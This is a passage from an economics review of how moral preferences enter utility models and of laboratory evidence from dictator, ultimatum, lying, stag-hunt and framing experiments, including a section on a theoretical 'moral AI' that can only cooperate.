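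In 2021, Bašić and Verrina put social and personal norms into one formula, with a weight γ_i on what others approve of and a weight δ_i on what the person herself thinks is right. This looks sensible, since a vegan, for example, may also care a little about her friends' opinion. But it adds another weight to fit, and the two weights are hard to estimate separately from people's choices when the social and personal ratings move together, as they will for most acts.

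### A dictator with invented ratings

Suppose a dictator rates keeping $10 at −0.6 and giving $5 at 0.8. Keeping has a utility of 10 − 0.6μ and giving has a utility of 5 + 0.8μ. She gives if 1.4μ is greater than 5, which means her μ must be above about 3.57.

Now the experimenter adds an option to take money from the recipient. Keeping the money looks acceptable compared with taking, so she rates it 0.1. The gap in rightness between giving and keeping shrinks to 0.7, so she gives only if μ exceeds 7.14.

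| | Utility of keeping $10 | Utility of giving $5 | She gives if μ exceeds | Choice if μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to take | 10 − 0.6μ | 5 + 0.8μ | 3.57 | gives (9 against 7) |
| Option to take | 10 + 0.1μ | 5 + 0.8μ | 7.14 | keeps (10.5 against 9) |

A person with μ = 5 therefore switches from giving to keeping, although neither the payments nor her concern for morality has changed. No function of the payments alone could produce the switch.

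The formula can also account for small gifts, which were hard to explain with Fehr and Schmidt's inequality formula. If a player can give $2 in the first game and rates that 0.3, she does best by giving $2 when her μ is between 2.22 and 6. But the researcher needs a separate rating for every possible gift.

Some economists use fewer numbers by assuming one ideal action and a penalty for departing from it. In a 2003 model by Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg, the penalty can be a constant times the square of the distance from the ideal. For a dictator whose ideal gift is $5 and whose constant is 0.25, the best gift is $3. The model defines the ideal as the action that would be best for everyone, so the ideal contribution to a public good can fall to zero if an organisation charges people who don't contribute and uses the money to provide the good itself. People then pay the fee and feel they have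 done their part, which is a plausible explanation of why paying for good deeds sometimes produces fewer of them.

### Homo moralis

Ratings have to come from somewhere, and an economist might prefer a theory that says which act is right without asking anyone. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull arrived at one in 2013 by studying which preferences could survive natural selection. They called its subject *homo moralis*. As Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, writes it, the utility of someone who does x while her partner does y is

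u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · w(x, y) + κ · w(x, x)

Here w(x, y) is what she gets, and w(x, x) is what she would get if her partner acted as she does. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. She is selfish if κ is 0, and if κ is 1 she follows something like Kant's rule and does whatever would be best if everyone did it.

In an example prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 90, a lone cooperator gets 10, mutual cooperation pays each player 55, and mutual defection pays each 20. One player thinks there is a 30% chance that her partner will cooperate.

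- If she cooperates, she expects 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 10 = 23.5. If everyone cooperated she would get 55.
- If she defects, she expects 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41. If everyone defected she would get 20.

Cooperating costs her 17.5 in expected money but gains her 35 on the universal test. Cooperating is worthwhile when 35κ > 17.5(1 − κ), that is, when κ is above one third.

An altruist instead adds her partner's payoff, weighted by α, to her own. In this game, cooperating raises her partner's expected payoff from 17 to 79.5 and lowers her own by 17.5, so she cooperates if 62.5α is greater than 17.5, or α is above 0.28. The thresholds are similar here, but they change differently as the player's belief changes.

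| Chance that the partner cooperates | *Homo moralis* cooperates if κ exceeds | Altruist cooperates if α exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Both thresholds rise because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 35 if her partner cooperates but by only 10 if he defects. The altruist's threshold also rises because her cooperation adds only 45 to the payoff of a partner who cooperates, compared with 70 for one who defects. This second reason doesn't apply to *Homo moralis*, who ignores her partner's payoff.

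The difference is sharper in the stag hunt, a game in which each hunter can catch a hare alone, worth 1, or join in hunting a stag. The stag is worth, say, 3 to each if both go after it, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Suppose a player is certain that her partner will hunt hares. An altruist hunts hares too, however large her α, because she would give up 1 by going after the stag and her partner would gain nothing. *Homo moralis* goes after the stag if 3κ is greater than 1. She gets nothing because she follows a rule that her partner doesn't, and nobody is better off. This makes a high κ look less attractive as a description of good conduct, though some people might admire her choice.

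*Homo moralis* also does surprisingly badly at explaining the simplest gift, where one player, the dictator, decides how much of $10 to give to another. Alger and Weibull extend their theory to games with unequal roles by supposing that players don't yet know which role they will have. Suppose a fair coin decides who is the dictator. If everyone followed a rule of giving g dollars, a player would get 10 − g dollars half the time and g dollars the other half, which averages $5 for every g. The moral part of her utility is therefore the same whatever she gives, while the selfish part is highest when she keeps everything. She gives only if each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last. For instance, if money is worth its square root, someone with κ = 0.5 gives $2.

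### Why evolution might favour it

In the evolutionary argument, people inherit their preferences and choose accordingly. How many descendants they have depends on the payoffs they actually receive, not on how good they feel about their actions. People can't see each other's preferences.

Suppose almost everyone does x, and a few mutants with different preferences do z. If people meet at random, a rare mutant hardly ever meets another mutant. But relatives tend to live near each other, so like may meet like more often than chance would suggest. Call r the probability that a rare mutant's partner is another mutant. The mutant's average payoff is then

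(1 − r) · w(z, x) + r · w(z, z)

This is the *homo moralis* formula with κ equal to r. If the existing population has that degree of morality, its members already choose the action that would earn a rare mutant the most, so a mutant who chooses a worse action must earn less. Alger states the result for any rival preference that can be written as a continuous function. The result doesn't rule out mutants who behave the same way for other reasons.

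In the prisoner's dilemma above, a population of cooperators earns 55 each. If r is 0.6, a rare defector earns 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 90 = 48 and dies out. If r is 0.4, it earns 62 and spreads. With random matching r is 0, and evolution favours plain selfishness.

Altruism with α equal to r is less secure against mutants. It leads to the same behaviour as *homo moralis* in some games, but in the stag hunt altruists can get stuck in an equilibrium where each hunts the stag only some of the time, and mutants who always hunt it then do better.

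The assumption that preferences are hidden affects which preferences evolution favours. Alger describes a fishing game in which two selfish players earn 16 each. If players can see each other's preferences, a spiteful mutant, who likes her partner to do badly, will fish harder, and the selfish partner will respond by fishing less. The mutant earns about 16.02 and can therefore invade. Visible preferences work like threats or promises, so in games of competition evolution can favour people who are less kind than r would imply, and in games of teamwork it can favour people who are kinder.

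This shows only that people with a κ could have survived evolution, not that real people have one. And if w is money, *homo moralis* cares only about payments. She would tell the Pareto white lie, since everyone would be richer if everyone told it, and she would make the same choice if the experimenter renamed "keeping" as "stealing".

### Utility defined on descriptions

A modeller can let words affect utility by changing what the utility function applies to. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) defines utility on "situations", which are complete and consistent sets of statements about the game, drawn from a language that the modeller chooses. If the language contains only statements about who plays which strategy, the result is ordinary game theory. Adding other statements lets players also have preferences about any other difference the language can express.

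In their first example, which is about belief, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only as a surprise. His utility is 1 if he proposes when she isn't expecting it or holds back when she is, and 0 otherwise. The strategy "propose" doesn't determine his utility by itself, because the utility also depends on whether the situation contains the statement "Alice believes that Bob will propose".

This can leave a game without any Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that nobody wants to change once everyone correctly expects them. Bob would rather wait if Alice knows he will propose, and would rather propose if she knows he will wait. If he tosses a coin to decide, Alice isn't sure he will propose, which counts as not believing it, so he should propose for certain. Older models avoid this by letting his utility fall smoothly as Alice's expectation rises, in which case a fair coin is an equilibrium.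 Bjorndahl and colleagues think people's expectations come in a few coarse levels, and they show that a weaker idea of rational play still works under mild conditions.

In the dictator game, the language could include both "she kept $10" and "the instructions called this stealing". Two situations with the same payments could then have different utilities, such as 10 and 4. The 2022 review by Capraro and colleagues treats moral preferences as a special case of this approach, in which the utility of a sentence reflects the moral value of the act it describes.

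That is probably the right level of generality for the evidence about wording, but it is still a framework rather than a formula because it leaves open which statements matter and by how much.

### Scoring the words

Capraro and Perc suggested getting the missing numbers from sentiment analysis, which scores a text by how positive or negative it is. If changing one word in a game's instructions changes what people think is right, a program might be able to estimate P from the instructions, and researchers would not have to survey people about every new game.

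In *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024) tried this on 61 sets of dictator-game instructions from 12 articles. They gave each set to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and told it to imagine 1,000 people in the country where the experiment took place. The model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how positively those people would view keeping everything, giving half and giving everything. The average scores were 2.60, 5.23 and 5.37, respectively.

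One approach calculates how much better the generous options sound than the selfish one, without committing to a full utility function. If giving half scores at least as high as giving everything, the measure is the score for giving half minus the score for keeping everything. Otherwise, it is the average of the two generous scores minus the score for keeping everything. In one experiment, the ordinary instructions scored 2.5 for keeping everything, 5.5 for giving half and 4.5 for giving everything, so the measure was 3. A version that mentioned helping others scored 2, 6 and 5, which raised the measure to 4, so that version should produce more generosity.

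Across the studies, a larger difference went with more generous choices. The average slope was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.13. If the outcome is the share of generous players, that is about 8 percentage points for each point of difference. The result is encouraging but modest. "Sentiment" may not be the right word for what GPT-4 scored, because the prompt was about what people would think of an action, which is close to the question Krupka and Weber asked their participants. Some of these published experiments may also have been in GPT-4's training data, in which case its scores could partly reflect memorized results. A stricter test would use new instructions and fix the weight on the score in advance.

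### A machine that cannot defect

All of these formulas put morality into the utility function. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) instead models a "moral AI" as an agent that acts for its owner and can only cooperate. The agent has fewer actions to choose from, but no preferences about right and wrong. The moral motive belongs to some of the people who use it.

The model makes the following assumptions.

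- People meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once.
- A share x of them are conditional cooperators, who get an extra utility b when both players cooperate. The rest care only about their own payoff.
- With the bonus, mutual cooperation is worth more to a conditional cooperator than successfully cheating a cooperator. But nobody can see what type anyone else is.
- Each person chooses, at no cost, either a moral AI or an unconstrained one that can cooperate or defect. Both players see which AI the other has chosen, and then they act.

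Ao and Wu illustrate the model with payoffs of 5 for temptation, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator, plus a bonus of 3. Without AI, a conditional cooperator cooperates only if she believes her partner is at least 50% likely to do the same. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, she cannot hold that belief, and everyone defects.

A moral AI changes this because the partner can see that it will cooperate. If everyone else has an unconstrained AI, a conditional cooperator who switches to a moral one meets another conditional cooperator with probability x. They then both cooperate instead of both defecting, and her payoff rises from 1 to 6, including the bonus. With probability 1 − x she meets a selfish person, who defects, and her payoff falls from 1 to 0. She therefore benefits on average from switching if x is above one sixth.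 When x is between one sixth and one half, the moral AI produces cooperation that people could not have achieved by themselves.

Suppose 30% of people are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, about 53% of them (16% of the population) adopt the moral AI. Selfish people never adopt it, and they cheat everyone who does. Excluding the bonus, which is a feeling and not a material gain, average earnings rise from 1 to 1.10 for conditional cooperators and from 1 to 1.64 for selfish people. Both groups are better off, but selfish people gain more.

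Ao and Wu then let the share of each type change over time, with the higher-payoff type growing. The share of conditional cooperators falls to one sixth of the population, at which point nobody wants the moral AI any more and everyone defects again. Ao and Wu call the technology self-liquidating because its success shrinks the group that wanted it.

This is a theoretical result with made-up payoffs, and its long-run part relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that people's moral motives spread or shrink according to material payoffs alone, which may be a poor description of how children or citizens acquire their values. It also matters that people are matched at random. In Alger's result, selfishness has the advantage under random matching, but some morality can survive when similar people tend to meet, and users of moral AIs would have an obvious reason to seek each other out.

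Ao and Wu relax some of the other assumptions. If people can see their partner's AI only half the time, commitment is worth less, and adoption stops when conditional cooperators fall to one third instead of one sixth, so poor visibility protects the cooperators. If the moral AI's restriction fails 10% of the time and its owner can then defect, the AI becomes slightly more attractive, and the cutoff falls to about 15.5%. The most hopeful change is to let people refuse to play. In one resulting equilibrium, everyone, selfish or not, uses a moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't, so all earn the same. But selfish people still come out ahead in other equilibria, and the model doesn't determine which will occur.

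### Constraints and utility terms

A partner can trust a machine more easily if its morality is a constraint rather than a term in its utility function. If a machine used Capraro and Perc's formula in Ao and Wu's game, with cooperation rated 0.8 and defection −0.6, cheating a cooperative partner would earn it 2 more, so it would cooperate only if the weight μ were above 1.43. If the payoffs were 100 times larger, μ would have to be above 143. To be sure the machine would cooperate, a partner would have to know the weight, the ratings and the size of the payoffs, whereas a partner of the moral AI only has to know which AI it is facing.

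The drawback is that the moral AI cooperates even with a selfish person who is certain to cheat, which its owner might well not want. Her bonus depends on both players cooperating, so she would defect against a known cheat if she could. Unlike the utility term, the constraint doesn't let her respond to her partner.

Economists have looked for something in between, and Tippit reviews a few attempts. The philosopher Joseph Heath describes choice as pruning a tree, where we cut off the impossible branches, then the forbidden ones, and pick the most desirable of those left. But his formula adds a score for an act's appropriateness to the expected utility of its results. In his example, three acts have appropriateness scores of 10, 6 and 0 and expected utilities of 3.2, 5 and 5.8. The first act wins with a total of 13.2, and the third comes last despite having the best results. The third would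 win if its expected utility were 8 higher, so the formula can select a forbidden act that pruning would have removed.

Matthew Rabin's model compares moral preferences with moral rules under uncertainty. An activity brings a person a benefit v between 0 and 1, and with probability q it does harm of size 1 to others. Someone who treats morality as a preference goes ahead if v is at least q. Someone who treats it as a rule refuses whenever q is above a fixed limit, such as 0.1. If v is 0.5 and q is 0.3, the first person goes ahead and the second refuses. The rule can also be the more permissive of the two. If v is 0.02 and q is 0.05, the rule-follower goes ahead for a trivial benefit because the risk is within the limit, while the other person refuses because the expected harm is greater than the benefit.

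Constraints can also create moral dilemmas, in which every available action is forbidden. The moral AI avoids them because it is always allowed to cooperate. A machine with a longer list of prohibitions would need another rule for these dilemmas.

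## Laboratory experiments: the same money under different actions, options and words

A moral term is necessary in these formulas only if people's choices depend on more than the payments. Experimenters test this by holding the payments fixed and changing something else, such as the other options available, the action that produces the payments, or the wording of the instructions. An outcome-based utility function always assigns the same number to the same payments, so if people choose differently when only the wording changes, no such function can describe all their choices.

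Most of these experiments randomly assign people to different versions, so a small difference between groups may be due to chance. In games with two active players, a change of wording may also affect only what players expect from their partners. For example, people cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in one called the "Wall Street Game", but a player who dislikes inequality would cooperate more if the name led her to expect her partner to cooperate. *The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019) cites a study by Ellingsen and colleagues in which this kind of effect vanished when the players moved one after the other. In a dictator game the recipient does nothing, so expectations about what he will do can't explain a change.

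### Other options on the menu

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) recruited undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Both players started with $5, and the dictator got another $5 and could pass on any part of it. Of 24 dictators, 17 (71%) gave something. Another 46 dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, and only 16 of them (35%) gave anything. According to the 2022 review by Capraro and colleagues, 20% took the dollar, so about 45% neither gave nor took. In the original game, 29% gave nothing.

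Fehr and Schmidt's inequality formula predicts a different result. The dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with $5. If the dictator's β is above 0.5, she gives $2.50 to make them equal, whether or not she could take a dollar instead. If it is below 0.5, she gives nothing in the original game and takes the dollar when she can. So the 71% who gave should have kept giving when taking was allowed, and everyone else should have taken the dollar.

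An unusual outcome-based function could explain part of the drop in giving. A dictator who likes taking $1 best, giving $2.50 next best and doing nothing least would switch from giving to taking once taking was allowed. But she would never switch from giving to doing nothing, because both options were available from the start. The strictest evidence against outcome-based functions is therefore the rise in the share who did nothing, from 29% to about 45%, but in groups this small that rise could easily be chance. The drop in giving from 71% to 35% is statistically significant, and it counts against every outcome-based function except those that rank doing nothing below both giving and taking.

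List also let 50 dictators take up to $5. Only five gave anything, and the median dictator took $4.50. In the last version the payments and options were the same, but both players had earned their money in a half-hour task that included sorting mail for a charity. This time 31 of 47 dictators neither gave nor took, 13 took and three gave. This comparison is cleaner than the others because only the way the players got the money changes.

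List argues that giving nothing is the most selfish thing a dictator can do in the ordinary game, where an experimenter who has just handed her money asks whether she would like to share it. When she can also take money, giving nothing looks less bad. He adds that a dictator in the ordinary game may give out of concern for the recipient or only to avoid appearing selfish to others or to herself. A dictator might also read the option to take as a hint that the whole $15 is hers to divide. The pattern seems fairly solid. Bardsley found it before List did, and *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) reports that the average gift was negative across eight dictator games with a taking option.

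In an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), some dictators paid $1 to leave a $10 game, which gave them $9 and the recipient nothing. A dictator who cares only about her own money should stay and keep $10. If she also cares about the recipient, she should stay, keep $9 and give him the other dollar. Disliking inequality doesn't explain leaving either, because in Fehr and Schmidt's formula leaving scores 9 − 9β and keeping everything scores 10 − 10β, which is higher for any β below 1.

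Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) let dictators leave the game, which led to the same payments as playing and keeping everything. Some people who gave money when they had to play chose to leave when they could. This directly contradicts outcome-based preferences. Perhaps these people didn't want to give but felt they couldn't refuse, and Krupka and Weber's participants did rate leaving as much less inappropriate than staying and keeping everything.

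In the ultimatum game, whether a responder accepts an offer can depend on what else the proposer could have offered. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) studied offers that gave the proposer $8 and the responder $2. Capraro and Perc report that responders were more likely to accept this split when the proposer's only alternative was to keep all $10 than when the alternative was $5 each. A responder with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences should decide the same way in both cases, because the payments are the same.

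Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) explained this result with norms. They found that the offer responders consider fair depends on what the proposer could have offered, and that responders tend to reject offers they consider unfair. But responders might also reject an offer just to get back at a greedy proposer. Offering $2 shows greed if the proposer could have split the money evenly, but not if his only alternative was to offer nothing. Such revenge depends on more than the payments, but it is hard to call it a preference for doing what is right.

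### Lies that would make both players richer

In an experiment on lying, Uri Gneezy (2005) compared people who could choose a division of money directly with people who had to misreport private information to get the same division. People were less willing to bring about the division when doing so required a lie.

Truth-tellers might still be protecting the person they would otherwise deceive. Erat and Gneezy, and separately Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues, removed this motive by testing lies that would benefit both players equally. For example, if the truth pays the sender $5 and the receiver $8, and a lie pays them $7 and $10, the lie makes both richer, raises the total and keeps the receiver $3 ahead. A sender with any of the usual social preferences should lie. Capraro and Perc report that a significant proportion of people still told the truth.

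In the original game, the receiver acts on the message, so a sender who expects not to be believed might tell the truth to mislead. This can't fully explain truth-telling, because results are similar when the receiver makes no active choice, according to the 2022 review.

Researchers also use a simpler task with no receiver. A participant privately rolls a die and is paid according to the number she reports. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but if far more than a sixth of participants report the best-paid number, some of them must have. Several studies have found that people tend to be honest even though lying would pay. Some of this honesty could come from concern for appearances, since a person who reports the best-paid number may worry that she looks like a liar even if she rolled it.

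The lying experiments are probably the hardest results for outcome-based preferences to explain. The payments favour the lie on every usual measure, and nobody has to compare different menus or interpret a strange word.

### One verb in the instructions

Capraro and Vanzo wanted sets of instructions that differed in a single word, so they gave dictators only two choices. Either the dictator got 50 cents and a stranger got nothing, or the reverse. In one version the choices were "steal from the other participant" and "don't steal from the other participant". The other versions replaced "steal" with "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost". With the last three verbs, the option without "don't" gave the stranger the money.

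Capraro and Vanzo recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. After removing duplicates and anyone who failed either of two comprehension questions, they had 567 participants, about 95 for each verb. They then asked 221 new people to rate how right or wrong each choice was. On a scale from −1 ("extremely wrong") to 1 ("extremely right"), the moral gap for a verb is the rating of the generous choice minus the rating of the selfish one. In the table comparing the verbs, the middle four percentages and the moral gaps are calculated from their published regression coefficients.

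| Verb | Share who let the stranger have the money | Moral gap compared with "boost" |
|---|---|---|
| boost | 5% | 0 |
| give | 9% | +0.11 |
| donate | 12% | +0.16 |
| demand | 15% | +0.28 |
| take | 15% | +0.44 |
| steal | 29.5% | +0.77 |

Generosity rises with the moral gap, and in the fitted model an extra half point roughly triples the odds that a person lets the stranger have the money. The ratings came from people other than the dictators, so dictators justifying what they had just done cannot explain the pattern.

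The evidence is less detailed than the table suggests. "Steal" differs significantly from every other verb, and "boost" also differs from "demand" and "take", but the remaining differences could be chance. Capraro and Vanzo also point out that when they compare two verbs at a time, the moral gap predicts generosity at exactly the same significance levels as the verbs do. This match is automatic, because with only two verbs the moral gap takes only two values and so carries the same information as the verb. Better evidence is that a single coefficient fits all the pairs about equally well, although many of the individual estimates are very imprecise.

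"Give" and "take" did not differ significantly, which fits a mixed record elsewhere. Two earlier studies found that dictators were more generous when the instructions presented the choice as taking from the recipient instead of giving to him, but Capraro and Vanzo list five later ones that did not. The effect of wording on dictators seems to need a word as strong as "steal". (GPT-4's predictions in the 2024 study by Capraro and colleagues included the effect of "steal" but missed that of "boost".)

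Confusion could explain some of the result. "Boost the other participant" is an odd way to describe handing over 50 cents, and the rating study included even odder choices, such as "Give from the other participant". The comprehension questions reduce this problem, but they used the same verbs, so different kinds of people may have failed them in different versions.

A different worry is that "steal" conveys information about the facts. Capraro and Vanzo took the word to mean taking something without the owner's consent, which implies that the money already has an owner. A dictator who reads it may conclude that the 50 cents belongs to the stranger. The word could then change only her view of whose money it is and leave her preferences about property the same. Capraro and Vanzo accept that their data don't show how words affect moral judgments, and they mention a feeling of ownership as one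 possibility.

Even so, about 70% of the people in this version chose the option called "steal" to get 50 cents. Switching the verb from "boost" to "steal" changed the choice of about one person in four, assuming the switch made no one less generous.

### Labels in other games

In the trade-off game, where people choose between equality and a larger total, labels have an even bigger effect. Capraro and Rand (2018) found this first, and Tappin and Capraro (2018) replicated it. Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos (2019) replicated it again with 436 people in *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation*. Each person chose how to pay themselves and two other players. One option paid everybody 13 cents, and the other paid one of the other players 23 cents instead. When the larger total was labelled "be generous" and the equal split "be ungenerous",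 83% chose the larger total. When the labels were "be unfair" and "be fair", only 38% did.

This swing of 45 percentage points is much larger than in the dictator game, but that doesn't mean people care more about labels here. The chooser gets 13 cents either way, so she loses no money by following the label. In Capraro and Perc's formula, even a person with a very small moral weight μ could switch if she had no strong view about the other players' money. The labels are also hard to ignore because the equal split is fairer in one ordinary sense and the larger total is more generous. A label may just draw attention to one of two values the person already holds.

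Eriksson and colleagues (2017) described a responder's refusal in the ultimatum game in two ways, though refusing cost both players the same money under either description. According to the 2022 review, people refused more often when the option was called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was called "reducing the proposer's payoff", and the difference came from what they thought was morally right. "Reducing" somebody's payoff sounds more spiteful than "rejecting" an offer, which sounds like something a person is entitled to do.

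Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) found that cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma differed when the two actions were labelled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" instead of "A" and "B". This is weaker evidence of moral preferences, since players may expect a partner to avoid an action called cheating.

*Morals Matter in Economic Games* (Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, 2013) tested whether moral cues change all choices about money or only those that involve another person. Four experiments encouraged either a motive of unity, which means caring for others as members of one's group, or a motive of proportionality, which means weighing costs against benefits. The cues were either different descriptions of the experiment's purpose or words flashed too briefly for people to notice. They changed how people treated a stranger but made no difference in a matching game played alone. People given unity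 cues treated the stranger as they treated themselves, while those given proportionality cues gave the stranger less. The results with descriptions are easier to trust, because many effects of unnoticed words have failed to replicate in other research.

### Choices that will probably never be carried out

Changing the words always leaves some doubt about how people interpret them. *Social preferences or sacred values* (Chen and Schonger, 2022) avoids this by keeping the words and options the same and changing only how likely the choice is to take effect.

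Suppose a donor divides some money between herself and a charity. With probability p, the experimenter carries out her decision. Otherwise he ignores it and pays out a fixed division that she knew about in advance. If she cares only about consequences, her expected utility is

p · u(the division she chose) + (1 − p) · u(the fixed division)

Her choice has no effect on the fixed division, and multiplying by p doesn't change which available division has the highest utility. She should therefore choose the same division for any p above zero. For example, for someone with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences and β = 0.6, splitting $10 evenly scores 5 and keeping it all scores 4. If p is one half and the fixed division leaves her with all $10, the expected scores are 4.5 and 4, so the even split is still best.

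The proof needs less than expected utility. It is enough that she never picks a gamble when another one stochastically dominates it.

Now suppose she also values having chosen to give, whether or not anyone carries out the choice. Let each dollar she keeps be worth 1 and choosing to give d dollars be worth 2√d. The fixed division again leaves her with all $10.

| Chosen gift | Expected utility if p = 1 | Expected utility if p = 0.5 |
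|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 10 |
| $1 | 11 | 11.5 |
| $4 | 10 | 12 |
| $9 | 7 | 11.5 |

She gives $1 when the gift is certain to go through and $4 when it has a 50% chance. Halving p, the probability that the gift goes through, halves the expected cost of each dollar she gives, but she values choosing to give it as much as before.

Capraro and Perc's formula makes the same prediction if rightness depends on the choice and not on its result. The dictator who rated keeping $10 at −0.6 and giving $5 at 0.8 will give if 1.4μ is greater than 5p. If her μ is 2, she keeps the money when payment is certain (p = 1) and gives when p is below 0.56.

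Someone who puts duty before everything else wouldn't change her choice either. She does what duty requires at every p, and considers consequences only when choosing between options that duty permits. So the test can detect people who trade duty off against consequences, but not people who care only about duty.

Chen and Schonger asked people to write down a donation to an aid organisation and seal it in an envelope. A public random draw then decided whether the experimenters opened the envelope or shredded it. If they shredded it, nobody else learned what the person had chosen. People donated 25% of the money on average when the chance of opening was 15 in 16, and 38% when it was 3 in 16. The experiment had only 71 participants, and the effect is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, though a comparison of medians does reach 5%.

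A larger online experiment with 902 people varied the chance that a decision would count from 100% down to 1%. Average donations rose from 18% at a chance of 100% to 27% at a chance of 1%. This trend is significant at the 5% level, and the estimate stays about the same, though less certain, after adjusting for things such as age and religion. The online version had no shredding, so the experimenters could see every choice.

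Chen and Schonger considered several other explanations, including that donors care about the charity's expected income. Let p be the probability that a donor's choice counts. If the charity gets nothing when her choice doesn't count, she should offer more as p falls, to make up for it. If the charity gets the whole sum in that case, she should offer less. They ran both versions in the laboratory, and donations rose in both as p fell, from 28% to 40% and from 20% to 34%. This seems to rule the explanation out, since it predicts that donations would fall in the second version.

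Alternatively, people might not bother to think about a choice that probably won't count, and might fall back on a generous habit. In the laboratory, they took about as long to decide at either probability. Online, they decided faster when the choice was certain to count, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Decision time is a crude measure of thought, but neither result supports the explanation.

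Self-image is harder to rule out. A woman who wants to think of herself as generous can write down a large donation at little expected cost, because the paper will probably be shredded. If it is, nobody else will learn what she chose, but she will still know. Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty partly because economists often model self-image as an investment with later consequences. The conceptual distinction is fair, but this woman would behave just like someone who felt a duty to choose well. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people value the choice itself, but much weaker evidence about why they do.

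Researchers often ask each participant for many decisions and then pay for one at random. If Chen and Schonger are right, this makes people look more generous than they would be if every decision counted. Surveys about imaginary money could have the same effect.

### Asking what is right before asking for money

If people care about doing what is right, reminding them of it might change what they do. Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2019) tested this in five experiments on Mechanical Turk, reported in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*. In the first, dictators had 20 cents to divide. Some first had to say what they personally thought was morally right, and others what their society would consider right. Dictators gave 30.6% of the money when asked either question, compared with 21.2% when asked neither.

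A similar question raised cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma from 32.9% to 48.0%. The effect also lasted into a second dictator game a few minutes later, where people who had answered the question gave 25.5% and the others gave 18.0%. The evidence that it carries over to a different kind of game is weaker, because none of four separate comparisons was significant and only an analysis that pooled them was.

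The last experiment involved real charities, and 1,662 of the 1,800 recruits remained after exclusions. People earned 50 cents for a short survey and could then donate some of it. Half of the appeals were for Emergency, an organisation that treats victims of war, and the other half were for victims of the attack in Nice, which had happened a day or so earlier. The moral question raised donations by about 44% overall, though this amounted to a few cents per person. The average gift rose from 5.85 to 8.29 cents for Emergency and from 8.93 to 13.04 cents for the Nice victims.

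No function of the payments predicts any of this. But a person who has just read a question about morality may guess that the researchers hope she will be generous, and may give to please them, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Capraro and colleagues accept that this effect could explain their results, and that the question may also make people think about their reputation. They reply that demand isn't a problem, because giving in to it is a way of following norms. That reply is enough for a charity that only wants more donations, but it doesn't defend the theory that people follow their personal norms, since someone who gives to please a researcher may not think that giving is right.

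In their 2021 review, Capraro and Perc cite this study as evidence that personal norms matter more than social ones. The results don't really support that, because the question about society raised giving by a statistically similar amount. A study by Schram and Charness, also described in the review, is more useful. Telling dictators what other people thought was right made them more generous only when their choices were public. This suggests that other people's approval matters less in private, though it doesn't show that a personal norm takes its place.

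### The stag hunt

Capraro and Rand used their trade-off game to find out why people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators should choose the larger total whatever its label if that is mainly what they want, but should choose whichever option has the good label if they mainly want to do what is right. They found that cooperators followed the label, and concluded that moral preferences drive cooperation.

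The 2019 study by Capraro and colleagues applied this method to the stag hunt and preregistered its hypotheses. A player could take a guaranteed 25 cents or try to cooperate. Cooperating paid 40 cents if the partner cooperated too, and 5 cents if not. Afterwards everyone played the trade-off game with one of the two sets of labels.

| Labels in the trade-off game | Stag hunt cooperation among those who chose the larger total | Stag hunt cooperation among those who chose the equal split |
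|---|---|---|
| "be generous" / "be ungenerous" | 61% | 63% |
| "be unfair" / "be fair" | 73% | 59% |

People who chose "be fair" cooperated less than people who chose "be unfair", the opposite of what we would expect if moral preferences explained cooperation. Capraro and colleagues conclude that a preference for efficiency, meaning a larger total, drives cooperation in this game. They suggest that anyone who picks the larger total even when it is labelled "be unfair" must care a great deal about efficiency.

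The evidence against the moral explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for efficiency is thin. The evidence for efficiency comes from one set of labels, with a p-value just under 0.05, and the other set shows no difference. The statistical model as a whole doesn't predict cooperation significantly. Its test statistic is 4.63, and with three predictors it would need to reach 7.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

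Plain self-interest may explain much of the cooperation. Cooperating earns more on average than the safe option if the partner is at least 57% likely to cooperate. 63% of players did, so a cooperator could expect about 27 cents, compared with 25 from the safe option. Someone who guessed this correctly had a reason to cooperate without caring about morality or the total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always costs the player money, which leaves more of the cooperation for a moral motive to explain.

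### What a framing effect can show about motives

A framing effect is a change in people's choices when only the description of the choice changes. If one appears in a game where the other person makes no decision, a utility function that depends only on the payments can't fully explain people's choices. The missing factor isn't necessarily moral, though. The word "steal" could make people keep the money less often by changing what they think is right, whom they think the money belongs to, or what they think the experimenter wants.

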